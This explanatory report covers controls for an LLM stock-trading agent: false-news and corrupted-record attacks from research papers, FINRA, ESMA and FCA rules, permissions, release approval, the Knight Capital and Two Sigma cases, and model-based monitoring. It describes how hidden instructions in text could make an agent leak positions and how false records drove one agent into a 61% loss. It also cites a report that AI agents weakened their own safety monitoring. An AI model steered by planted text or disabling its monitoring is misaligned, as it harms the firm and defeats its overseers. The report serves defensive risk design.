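In the backtests in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a single false story did little lasting damage. Wang and Saxena then planted false stories daily for two months. The trading account had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow the same amount. False good news increased the account's final value by $1,309 on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, but it also deepened the account's worst fall by 7.9 percentage points. False bad news cost the account $309 on average. A firm that watches only for losses could miss an attack that happens to make money.

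In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested agents with $5,000 each on one October's data for about 100 Nasdaq shares. An agent that chose its own tools returned 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% when the researchers added false news. An agent that followed fixed steps returned 5.8% with false news, and its portfolio's value fluctuated much less. The comparison can't show whether fixed steps protect an agent, because it doesn't include a run of the fixed-step agent with genuine news. That agent's undisturbed runs elsewhere in the paper returned only about 1%.

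Corrupted instructions and records did more harm than false news. The agent that chose its own tools made 391 trades instead of 47 when the researchers reversed the directional cues in its instructions, and its return fell from 7.8% to 0.9%. False position data produced the worst result, a 61% loss, because the fixed-step agent kept reading that it still held a share and kept selling until it had a huge short position. These are single runs over one month without trading costs, so the exact figures mean little. The example firm's order system can easily prevent the short-selling failure, because it calculates holdings from its own records and can reject any sale of shares that the firm doesn't own.

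False news becomes more dangerous when many agents read it. Wang and Saxena simulated the market for a thinly traded share, using the responses they had measured from three models. The false headline alone moved the price by 0.1%, but with 400 agents the price fell by about 9.6%. Requiring agents to check a second source eliminated their effect, but when the check failed for half of them, the price still crashed in 88% of runs. The example agent trades shares in much larger companies, and it would take far more selling to move their prices this much.

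The second source also has to be independent, so two websites that copy the same agency report should count as one source. The historical hoaxes would probably all have passed a check of the sender's name, because they came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a genuine press-release service.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, the benefit of adding more agents depended on how they worked together. When three analyst agents reported to another agent that combined their views for the trader, the attacks' success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated each other instead, it stayed at 74%, because the discussion produced an apparent consensus around the false story. The test covered only eight shares, but it is a good reason not to count a debate between agents as a second source.

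### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Without prescribing answers, FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to involve people, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions.

In January 2026, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, invited firms to describe their experience with agents. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reports that his list of emerging uses included agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders with varying degrees of human oversight.

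*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026. The report suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, with no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. It also suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. By then, a quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

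Taken literally, the suggestion about trading systems would rule out the example agent at a US firm. But it is a suggested practice, and FINRA stated in its previous report that such practices create no new requirements. A firm can choose not to follow it but should expect an examiner to ask why, since Rule 3110 still requires a reasonable system of supervision.

The simplest way to follow the advice is to let the agent draft orders and have an employee check and send them. At three minutes per order, checking 20 orders a day would take an hour, which the example firm could easily manage. Checking 2,000 orders a day would take about a dozen full-time employees.

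Alternatively, the firm can give the agent no login to the trading system and let it submit requests in a fixed format to a separate program, which checks them and sends the orders. Someone who took control of the agent would then gain no trading password and could request only one kind of action. But if the program sends every request that passes its checks, the agent still decides what to trade, and an examiner could fairly say that the agent can still reach the trading system. The firm would do better to record this setup as a departure from FINRA's advice, along with its reasons and the other controls, than to claim that it has followed the advice.

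Some retail brokers let customers trade through agents. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for this by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Because these agents act for customers, FINRA's advice on a firm's own agents may not apply to them, although the broker must still control their orders. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman about such services, arguing that agentic trading raises serious questions about investor protection and brokers' responsibilities, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

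### Permissions for the example agent

The example firm can give each task one of four permissions. "Read" lets the agent see information without changing it. "Propose" lets it draft something for an employee to approve or reject. "Act" lets it go ahead within limits that other software enforces. "Never" means that the agent has no account or connection for doing the task, whatever its instructions say.

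| Task | Permission | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Look up prices, holdings and completed trades | Read | Almost nothing |
| Read company announcements and two licensed news services | Read | Stories that appear elsewhere first |
| Search social media and the open web | Never | Early rumours, some of them true |
| Place orders based on a company announcement or two independent reports | Act, within the gateway's limits | Little |
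| Place orders based on a single news report | Propose | Speed, and some of an employee's time |
| Cancel its own unexecuted orders | Act | Little, though a misled agent may cancel good orders |
| Save notes for later days | Propose | Some of an employee's time |
| Alert the trading desk | Act, to one internal address | Almost nothing |
| Write to anyone outside the firm | Never | The ability to question companies or negotiate with dealers |
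| Run code | Never | Some kinds of analysis |
| Receive summaries from the second agent | Read, in fixed fields such as sales and profit | Detail and nuance |
| Change its instructions, permissions, order limits or the position record | Never | Nothing it needs for trading |

Some of these permissions are risky mainly in combination. An agent that reads outside text and knows the firm's positions should have no way to send messages outside the firm, because an instruction hidden in the text could make it leak the positions. The fixed fields also help keep hidden instructions from reaching the example agent. A field that accepts only a number can't contain an instruction, although the number may still be false.

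Ordinary software has to enforce the rule that each order needs two sources, since the agent might claim to have them when it doesn't. The agent can name the documents behind each order, and the software can check that they exist, mention the right company and come from different services. The software can't easily check whether the documents support the trade or whether one service copied the other, so an employee should review a sample of orders.

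The evidence is mixed on what a firm loses by closing off the open web. *Track or Follow?* (2026) found no detectable gain from web news in its trading system, whose forecasts best matched price moves on the day of the news itself. But the system recovered little more than a third of an artificial signal the researchers had planted as a check, so it may have missed real information in the news. In *TradeTrap*, genuine news raised one agent's one-month return from 7.8% to 11.6% but more than doubled its volatility. The example agent would keep its licensed services, so it would lose only part of any such benefit.

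The firm can estimate the cost of the single-report rule from its shadow decisions. If 300 of the 1,000 rested on one report, the rule would hold about six orders a day, or 1,500 a year. An employee who spent three minutes on each would need 18 minutes a day. If the wait made the price 0.02% worse on average, each €250,000 order would cost an extra €50, for a total of €75,000 a year.

Without the rule, a planted story could lead the agent to buy up to its €1 million limit in one share, and a 5% fall would then cost the firm €50,000. On these numbers, the rule saves money only if it prevents at least two such losses a year. A firm that expects fewer could let the agent place a fifth of the order immediately and hold the rest until a second report arrives or an employee approves it. That would cut the cost of waiting to €60,000 a year and limit the first purchase on a false story to €50,000.

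This calculation leaves out the losses other investors suffer when many agents trade on the same false story. A supervisor may therefore have good reason to ask for a second source even where the firm's own figures don't justify one.

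## Approving an agent's release and later changes

The example firm now has test results, order limits and a list of permissions for its agent, but someone still has to approve it for trading. Conventional code stays the same until a programmer changes it, but an agent can also change because its supplier updates the model or because its own notes build up. The firm therefore has to approve the release and then keep checking that the agent it is running is still the one it approved.

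### Who signs, and what they can know

A person designated by senior management must authorise the agent's release. Article 11 of the European Commission's RTS 6 also requires a designated person to review every material change to the live trading environment before it is made, with a depth of review proportionate to the size of the change.

This approver can check the inventory entry, the test results, the limits and the gateway tests, but nobody can say how the agent will respond to news unlike anything in the tests. The agent passed all 1,000 scenarios but could still make about 15 bad decisions a year. The approval record should state the size of the risk the approver is accepting.

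Article 2 requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. ESMA concludes from this that algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions.

An agent is easier to review in one respect, because a compliance officer who can't read code can read its instructions and object to a sentence in them. But an instruction not to trade on rumours only shows what the firm wants, not whether the agent will follow it. The agent's written reasons are weak evidence of why it made a trade, because a model can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with its choice.

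The firm could check the officer's understanding by describing 20 situations from the shadow run and asking what the agent did in each. If the agent bought in 15 of them, an officer who always answered "buy" would get 15 right, so the officer would have to get more than 15 right to show a useful understanding of the agent.

The UK's yearly staff certification covers more than the people who approve releases. The FCA's definition includes approving an amendment to any part of an algorithm and sets no minimum size, so whoever approves a one-line edit to an agent's instructions probably needs a certificate. The definition also includes deciding whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, and it applies to algorithms the firm buys as well as those it builds.

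If several people approve different aspects of a release, all of them count as approvers. If people of different seniority approve the same aspect, only the most senior counts, unless the firm's procedures let that person approve it without reviewing the junior's decision in detail, in which case both count. The AI team therefore remains responsible when a senior manager approves whatever it recommends.

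FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* requires people who must register in the US as designers of a strategy to pass a general securities exam and a securities trader exam. In its order approving the requirement, the SEC (2016) noted that they must meet the same standard of knowledge as traditional traders. The exams concern securities rules, so someone could pass both without knowing that a language model can give different answers to the same question.

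The US registration requirement was meant to ensure that registered people understand both the intended strategy and its technical implementation. A head trader and a lead developer can cover both for ordinary software, but the people who know most about an agent's model work for its supplier and don't need to register. If a firm buys an algorithm and doesn't significantly modify it, only the person who monitors its performance must register. The example firm's staff, however, wrote the instructions that turn a general-purpose model into a trading strategy, so a US firm in the same position should treat the staff who wrote its instructions as the designers.

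The SEC says the chief executive's yearly certificate under the Market Access Rule is separate from the one FINRA's Rule 3130 requires, although a firm can build on the same process. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* includes a question for firms about how they use tests of their controls to support the market access certificate.

| Person | Role | What the person can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
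| Designated approver (EU and UK) | Authorises releases and substantial updates | Versions, test results, limits and permissions | How often the agent will fail on unfamiliar news |
| Compliance officer (EU and UK) | Must understand the algorithm in general terms | The instructions and a sample of decisions | Why the model made a particular choice |
| Registered designer (US) | Designs or significantly modifies the strategy | The instructions, tools and trading rules | How the model will interpret the instructions |
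| Chief executive (US) | Certifies the controls each year | Evidence that the controls reject bad orders | Whether the review considered every way the agent could fail |

The chief executive's statement is the easiest to support, because order controls behave predictably. But the chief executive still relies on other people's work when signing it, as Knight Capital found in 2012.

### Knight Capital's failed release

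Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012, it installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code was meant for all eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

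The missed server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and had not retested the function afterwards.

On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

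Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

The firm had installed the new code on its servers in stages over several days, but the exchange programme had not started. The code therefore handled none of the orders it was written for until 1 August, when it began handling them at full volume.

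An agent could fail in a similar way if its parts don't match. New instructions might refer to a tool when one server still has the old version, or a tool might stay connected after the firm has removed it from the inventory. Before each trading day, software can compare every file with the approved version and keep the agent switched off if any differ. The firm can't check the supplier's model this way because it doesn't have a copy.

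Returning to the previous version is also harder with an agent. Suppose a new model misreads several announcements and saves its conclusions in the agent's notes before the firm switches back. The old model will read those notes and may act on them. The example firm should save a copy of the notes at every change and restore it along with the model, instructions and tools.

Knight's chief executive had signed the yearly certificate in March 2012. It stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. The wording was accidental, but the SEC treated it as a violation. More seriously, the reviews behind the certificate had never covered the possibility that the order-sending software could malfunction. The firm paid $12 million to settle the first case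 under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013).

### How ten UK firms release algorithms

The FCA's August 2025 review suggests that release procedures have become more formal since then. The review covered ten large, medium and small firms. The FCA first read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested data and met the firms to examine particular areas.

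Most firms the FCA reviewed had documented procedures that made clear who was accountable for developing, testing and deploying an algorithm, and a consistent definition of a material change. They released algorithms slowly, and the FCA praised firms that began with small pilot trades and examined them closely. Many repeated the full review when a well-established algorithm moved to a new market.

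Some firms went further and required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, or looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as immaterial. Looking for misclassified changes suits an agent particularly well, because an edit that looks harmless to its writer may affect many of the agent's decisions. At some firms, compliance staff questioned developers before an algorithm's release about how it would behave in the market.

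The weaknesses were mostly in paperwork and technical knowledge. Some firms had outdated policies or had not written down what counted as a material change, and some boards received no information about deployments. Some inventories omitted the people approved to operate an algorithm. Some firms that used third-party algorithms did not understand well how their suppliers had developed them. Any firm using a commercial language model will have this problem to some degree.

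The review covered a small sample of ten firms and relied heavily on documents the firms wrote themselves. The published findings do not discuss language models. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), two of the firms had to give the regulator attestations, which are formal statements about meeting its requirements.

### Starting small

Article 8 of RTS 6 requires firms to set limits before they release an algorithm. These limits cover the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the positions, and the number of venues. The European Commission's preamble calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at first, even for an algorithm that has already worked on another venue. The article gives no figures and doesn't specify when a firm may relax the limits.

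The example firm might release its agent like this:

| Limit | First week | Next four weeks | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Venues | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Largest parent order | €5,000 | €10,000 | €500,000 |
| Parent orders a day | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Largest position in one share | €10,000 | €20,000 | €1 million |
| Total holdings | €50,000 | €800,000 | €10 million |

If it traded only five of its 40 shares, the agent would probably send about a dozen orders in the first week. That is enough to check that real orders, confirmations and position records work together, which shadow running can't test.

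If the firm limited the agent to five of the 40 shares for the next four weeks, it would see about 50 more orders. Even if none of those orders were bad, the agent could still make nearly 300 bad decisions a year. With all 40 shares, the firm would see about 400 orders, and a clean record would lower that figure to about 37. It is therefore better to limit the size of the orders than the list of shares.

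Telling the agent to place smaller orders would change its instructions, so the firm would be piloting a slightly different agent from the one it tested. The order system could instead divide each order by 25, so that a €250,000 order becomes €10,000, and multiply the holdings by 25 before showing them to the agent. The firm would still learn little from the pilot about how full-sized orders move prices.

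A few weeks of results in a public trading contest are weak evidence of skill. In Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each traded crypto derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60%.

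Each model had only one account, so the contest couldn't show how much a model's result would vary if it traded again. Suppose borrowing and volatile prices made each account's value move by about 5% on a typical day. Over 17 days, the typical movement would be 5% × √17, or about 21%. If six traders with no skill had independent results that varied this much, the best would gain about 26% on average. Qwen's 22% gain is therefore no evidence of skill. The largest losses are harder to explain by luck, so the contest gave better grounds for rejecting some set-ups than for approving the winner.

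The example agent's pilot has the same problem. Assume that its orders gain 0.1% on average, or €250 on a full-sized order, and that individual results typically vary by 2%. After n independent orders, the uncertainty in the average is:

2% / √n

After 400 orders the uncertainty is 0.1%, as large as the gain itself. A good agent would have about a one-in-six chance of showing a loss, and an agent with no skill would have the same chance of appearing to gain at least 0.1% an order. The firm would need about 1,600 orders, or 80 trading days, for the gain to be twice the uncertainty. In practice it would need more, since orders placed on the same day often make or lose money together.

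Managers should base any decision to raise an agent's limits on the errors that staff find in its pilot orders. They may be tempted to raise the limits because the agent is making money, but the trading rules don't require it to be profitable. The firm can also run five copies of the agent in shadow on the same news and prices. If one copy gains 4% and another loses 3%, managers will have less reason to trust the result of a single live account.

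### Which changes are material

A firm that has approved an agent has approved one version of it. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance, and treats "substantial update" as meaning the same. Firms must test the algorithm again after such a change, and must approve, record and timestamp it. ESMA's briefing lists six kinds of change after which it is good practice to consider retesting:

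- the logic that determines price, timing or quantity
- execution, such as order types or how the algorithm divides orders
- scope, such as new instruments or venues
- risk controls, including thresholds and alerts
- external dependencies, such as suppliers, data feeds and access arrangements
- adaptive parts, such as retrained machine-learning components

The word "may" makes the definition very broad for an agent, because every word the model reads can affect its output. A programmer can often show that renaming a variable has no effect on a conventional algorithm, but nobody can show the same for a reworded instruction. But if the firm treated every edit as a full release, it would have a strong incentive to leave known mistakes in the instructions.

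Article 11 allows the depth of the review to match the size of the change. The example firm could run the agent on a standard set of 100 events before and after each edit. It would do a full retest only if the decisions differed more than they usually do between two runs of the same version. The table applies this approach to six events.

| Event | Kind of change in ESMA's list | Material? | Response |
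|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Logic; external dependency | Yes | Full retest and a new pilot |
| Edited instructions | Logic | Yes, unless the firm can show otherwise | Standard events; a full retest if decisions change |
| New tool | Scope or external dependency, depending on the tool | Yes | Security tests, then the events that could involve the tool |
| Accumulated notes | Adaptive part | Not each note, but the total can be | Standard events every week, with and without the notes |
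| New data feed | External dependency | Yes | Replay old and new feeds side by side; test with false items |
| Supplier's unannounced update | Logic; external dependency | Yes | Stop the agent when the firm detects the change, then retest |

US firms may answer differently on two of these. According to the SEC, FINRA generally counts a change to an algorithm's code as a "significant modification" if it affects the strategy's logic, but doesn't count a change of data feed. Excluding feed changes makes sense when both feeds carry the same prices, but two news services may report the same event in different words, and the wording can change an agent's decision. A firm should count edits to an agent's instructions as significant modifications because they affect the strategy's logic, even though instructions aren't code in the ordinary sense.

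The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets a stricter standard for the firms it supervises. The PRA's *Testing and deployment* states that any variation of an algorithm should count as a new one, with separate testing and approval by a team that didn't develop it. Its example is a regional variation, so the PRA may have meant only versions that run side by side. If it also meant successive edits, a firm that changed its agent's instructions every week would need to test and approve about 50 new algorithms a year. Such a firm would benefit from releasing several edits together.

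### Small changes that add up

ESMA warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested. Suppose the example firm edits the instructions once a month, each edit changes 3% of the agent's decisions, and the firm retests only when more than 5% change. Every edit passes. If the edits affect decisions independently, the share that at least one edit has changed by the end of the year is:

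1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 31%

The firm can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested version instead of the previous month's. The second edit would then bring the total to 5.9% and trigger a retest.

The agent's notes need the same treatment. An employee at the example firm approves each note but mainly checks whether it is true. If the agent saves two accurate notes each trading day about companies that disappointed investors, it will have about 500 by the end of the year and may have become less likely to buy anything. The firm can measure the combined effect of the notes added since approval by running the standard events twice, once with the current notes and once with the notes from the day of approval.

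A supplier's unannounced update is the hardest change to handle, because Article 11 requires a review before the change and the firm learns of the update only afterwards, if at all. Some suppliers offer fixed versions, and a contract can require notice, but the firm also needs its own way to detect changes.

A firm can check whether the model has changed by asking it the same questions every morning. Suppose the approved version buys in 90% of runs on one event. The firm runs that event 100 times before the market opens and keeps the agent switched off if it buys 81 times or fewer. Random variation alone would cause about one false alarm a year. If an update reduced the true rate to 75%, the check would detect it on the first morning more than nine times out of ten. If the rate fell only to 85%, the check would probably miss it that day, so the firm should also add up the results over several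 weeks. The firm also needs to test a range of events, since an update may change the agent's behaviour only on certain kinds of news.

### If the model changes every two months

If the supplier releases a new model every two months and the example firm adopts each one, the firm would have to run its test plan six times a year. Each run involves about 5,080 decisions across replay, invented scenarios, repeats and shadow running. Six runs would therefore take more than 30,000 decisions, six times as many as the agent makes in live trading. The firm would also need to repeat the conformance tests for each model and send a new certificate to both venues, making 12 certificates a year.

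The staff time is manageable. If the firm replaces 200 of the 1,000 scenarios in each round, at 15 minutes each, that takes 50 hours. Checking a tenth of the test decisions at three minutes each takes another 25 hours. Six rounds would take about 450 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of one employee's time, not counting repairs when a test fails.

A bigger problem is that each model would be out of date before the firm had finished approving it. The shadow run takes 50 trading days and the pilot another 25, but the two months between model changes contain only about 42. Even if the agent went live immediately, it would send only about 830 orders before the next change, around half the number needed to tell whether it makes money.

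It seems better for the firm to adopt every second model than to shorten the shadow run to ten days, which would leave it with about 200 decisions instead of 1,000. Adopting every second model would give the firm about 83 trading days between changes, enough for the 75 days of shadow running and pilot trading if it prepares the other tests alongside them. Meanwhile, the old version can continue to trade under its own identifier, within a limit on the two versions' combined holdings.

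Under this schedule, each version stays in use until about 158 trading days after its release, so the supplier has to keep it available for nearly eight months. The firm would also always trade on a model that is at least three and a half months old. That is a disadvantage if newer models make fewer mistakes, but a firm that switches immediately has no evidence that the new model does so with the firm's own instructions and tools.

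Some changes can't wait for this schedule. If the firm finds that its agent misreads share splits, it can block orders in the affected shares the same day, because tightening a limit needs much less testing than rewriting the instructions. It can then correct the instructions in the next release.

### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

Approving changes to an agent depends on people reporting them. Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager with more than $60 billion, discovered that one of its employees had failed to do so. According to *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, a case summary by the law firm Carlton Fields, the SEC alleged that the employee made dozens of unauthorised changes to model parameters between 2021 and 2023, affecting 14 live trading models. Some clients lost about $165 million, while others gained more than $400 million that the intended strategies would not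 have produced.

The SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in some of Two Sigma's models by March 2019, but the firm waited until August 2023 to address them. Employees had also warned senior management about the access that allowed such changes. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million and agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a charge about whistleblower protection. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025).

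When Two Sigma uncovered the scheme, the employee made further changes to hide the earlier ones, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). Prosecutors later charged the employee with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering.

The SEC brought the case under the law on investment advisers. The Market Access Rule would have been a poor fit, because a changed model can still send orders of normal size. RTS 6 addresses the problem more directly by requiring a record of when each material change was made, what it was, and who made and approved it. But an employee who wants to hide a change won't fill in the record, so the software has to create it automatically.

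An agent gives a dishonest or careless employee more ways to change how it trades. Adding "prefer companies with strong momentum" to its instructions could alter the portfolio as much as changing a parameter, and would look like ordinary editing. A false note that the agent reads could have the same effect without any change to the instructions.

The example firm should therefore store the instructions, settings, tool descriptions and notes in a system that requires a second person's approval and keeps every earlier version. The software that starts the agent should load only approved versions, and the developers should not be able to edit the live copy. Someone who is outside the team and does not report to the head of the desk should also be able to read the history. In Two Sigma's case, the employee or the employee's own staff had developed the models that were changed.

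### The yearly self-assessment

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires firms to review and validate their algorithms, governance, continuity plans and overall compliance every year. The risk management function writes a validation report with help from technical staff, and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. Internal audit, where a firm has it, audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must correct the deficiencies. The UK text in the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), amended in October 2025, keeps the same steps.

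ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether they comply with each relevant one, and give their reasons. National supervisors should also look at AI here, but the briefing contains no separate template for it, so the simplest approach is to add the agent to each article it affects. For the example agent, the most important entries would be:

- **Article 2:** what compliance staff know about the agent, and how the firm checked
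- **Article 4:** what the supplier has disclosed about the model, and what the firm still doesn't know
- **Article 5:** the test results for each version that traded during the year, with the failure rates they can't rule out
- **Article 8:** the limits at each stage of release, and the reasons for raising them
- **Article 11:** every change to the model, instructions, tools and notes, including any that the firm discovered afterwards
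- **Article 15:** how often each order control stopped the agent

Some firms in the FCA's review had left IT outsourcing and compliance training out of their self-assessments. These are two of the hardest sections to get right for a firm that uses another company's language model to trade, and a supervisor should probably read them first.

A yearly schedule doesn't suit an agent well. If the example firm adopts a new model three times a year but assesses only the one in use in December, the report will leave out most of the year's trading. It may also describe a model that the firm retires a few weeks after senior management approves the report. The firm can avoid both problems by updating the entries at every model change. The yearly report then combines assessments that the firm has already used to make decisions.

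## Monitoring, stopping and reconstructing an agent's trading

Once the example agent is live, staff have to notice when its trading goes wrong, stop it safely and work out afterwards what happened. The EU rules cover monitoring and emergency stops in some detail but require few of the records that would explain an agent's decision.

### Real-time monitoring

Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading whenever they are sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must the risk management function or another independent risk control function. The independent monitors may work for an outside company, but they must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's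 traders, and does not think an IT department has the powers to challenge them.

The monitoring system must alert staff within five seconds of the relevant event. It must also alert them when an algorithm triggers a venue's circuit breaker, an automatic pause in trading. Supervisors and venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, so the firm must test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

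An alert can lead to a wider response than an order control, which can stop only an order. According to ESMA, a firm might stop using an algorithm for one share, one market or one client, or stop using it altogether. It might also cancel orders, withdraw from the market or use its kill function. ESMA expects firms to have written procedures that match the response to the likely disruption.

The example firm could start with these alerts:

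| Event | First response |
|---|---|
| The gateway blocks an order | Hold further orders in that share and direction |
| The agent places a third order in one share and direction in a day | Suspend trading in that share until an employee has read the sources |
| The holdings in the agent's reasoning differ from the firm's record | Suspend the agent |
| The agent requests a tool it is not allowed to use | Suspend the agent and check for an attack |
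| The model takes more than a minute to respond | Reject the order and fetch new prices |
| A circuit breaker halts one of the 40 shares | Cancel the agent's unexecuted orders in that share |

Software can raise all of these alerts within five seconds, but the mistake may have happened much earlier. Suppose the agent confuses two companies and buys the wrong share. Its first order looks normal, and the alert comes only with the third, by which time the agent has committed €750,000. The firm has still met the five-second deadline, because the relevant event was the third order, not the agent's mistake.

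If two people watched only the example agent for eight and a half hours a day each, they would spend 4,250 hours a year on 5,000 orders, or 51 minutes per order. In practice they would watch many algorithms at once. ESMA accepts that monitoring resources can vary with the type and volume of trading.

US rules are less specific. Neither FINRA's Rule 3110 nor the Market Access Rule sets a deadline for alerts or requires two independent groups of monitors. A US firm could rely more on reviewing trades afterwards, although it would have to defend that as reasonable for an agent that trades all day.

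### Whether a person can keep up

A person can read about 20 words in five seconds, so software has to raise the alerts. People can only help decide how to respond, and whether they have time to understand the agent depends on how fast the agent trades.

Suppose the agent writes 3,000 words of reasoning before each order. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, an employee needs 12.5 minutes to read them. By then, the execution program has sent three of the 24 child orders, worth about €31,000, and the employee can still stop the rest. One person could read the reasoning for all 20 daily orders in just over four hours.

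Checking the reasoning takes much longer, because the employee also has to read what the agent read. A results statement of 20,000 words adds 83 minutes. By the time the employee finishes, the program has sent 20 child orders worth about €208,000. On a busy morning, a dozen companies might publish results and the agent might place a dozen orders at once. Reading the reasoning alone would then take two and a half hours, half an hour longer than the orders take to execute.

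Human oversight of the example agent is therefore realistic on most days, mainly because the agent trades slowly. An agent that placed 2,000 orders a day with the same amount of reasoning per order would need about 52 people to read that reasoning full-time. For such an agent, a firm that promises its supervisor "human oversight" can offer only a review of alerts and samples.

People miss errors even when they have enough time. At Citigroup, a trader clicked through hundreds of warnings, and Knight Capital's staff generally did not read the 97 emails that might have prevented its loss. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of computer advice to clinicians and found that clinicians given wrong advice were about 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those given none. An agent's well-written argument for a trade could influence an employee in the same way. The employee should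 therefore use the news and the order to decide whether the trade makes sense before reading the agent's reasons.

A heavy workload makes this worse. The FCA's 2025 review of trading firms found that some had a few staff handling a large volume of market abuse alerts, which put those staff under significant pressure. Other firms checked a random sample of the alerts staff had closed, and the example firm could do the same with its trading alerts.

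A firm could also measure its monitors' attention by adding one invented bad decision a week to the cases they review. If they missed ten of the roughly 50 added in a year, the firm should assume they also miss about a fifth of the real bad decisions, or more if the invented ones are easier to spot.

### Using another model as a monitor

A second language model can read everything the agent reads and writes, faster than any employee could. AI companies already monitor their own agents in this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers, starting with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The example firm could copy the layers that read text, but not the probes, because it has no access to the internal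 activity of its supplier's model.

According to LLMBase, an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported and others they had not, which suggests that a model detects more than busy employees do. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts that needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests. Employees report only the problems they happen to see, so matching their reports is a fairly easy test, and it doesn't show how much both the monitor and the employees missed.

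The monitor should read the whole session, because an agent can break a rule through a series of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI built such a monitor for long-running tasks after finding that its models became worse at retaining instructions as a task went on. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to check it, and the user can resume it after a false alarm.

These systems are slow by the standards of trading rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI was monitoring model training and testing, where half an hour may be acceptable. In the hour that these two steps allow, the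 example agent would already have sent half of its order to the market.

The example firm could adopt the same default with a shorter limit, so that the order system suspends the parent order if nobody clears an alert within five minutes. At most one more child order would then reach the market while the employee decides.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it was monitoring, which would add modestly to the example agent's costs. False alarms may cost more, since employees have to deal with them. Suppose 15 of the agent's 5,000 yearly decisions are bad, and the monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the good ones. It would raise about 113 alerts a year, of which 13 or 14 would be real. Staff could manage two alerts a week, even with seven out of eight false. If the monitor flagged 20% of good decisions instead, it would raise about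 1,000 alerts a year. Only one in 75 would be real, and staff would soon expect every alert to be false.

The monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent. If both read a note that names the wrong takeover target, the monitor may not flag the purchase. The firm should give the monitor independent information, such as an official list of company names and share codes, and preferably use a model from another supplier. The monitor does not replace the independent risk function in Article 16, which must be able to challenge a trader and take responsibility for the outcome.

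In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine work had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This is a good reason to keep monitoring software where a trading agent cannot change it.

### What the kill function leaves running

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires that, in an emergency, a firm be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. The firm must also be able to trace each order to its source, which lets it cancel one agent's orders and leave the others in place.

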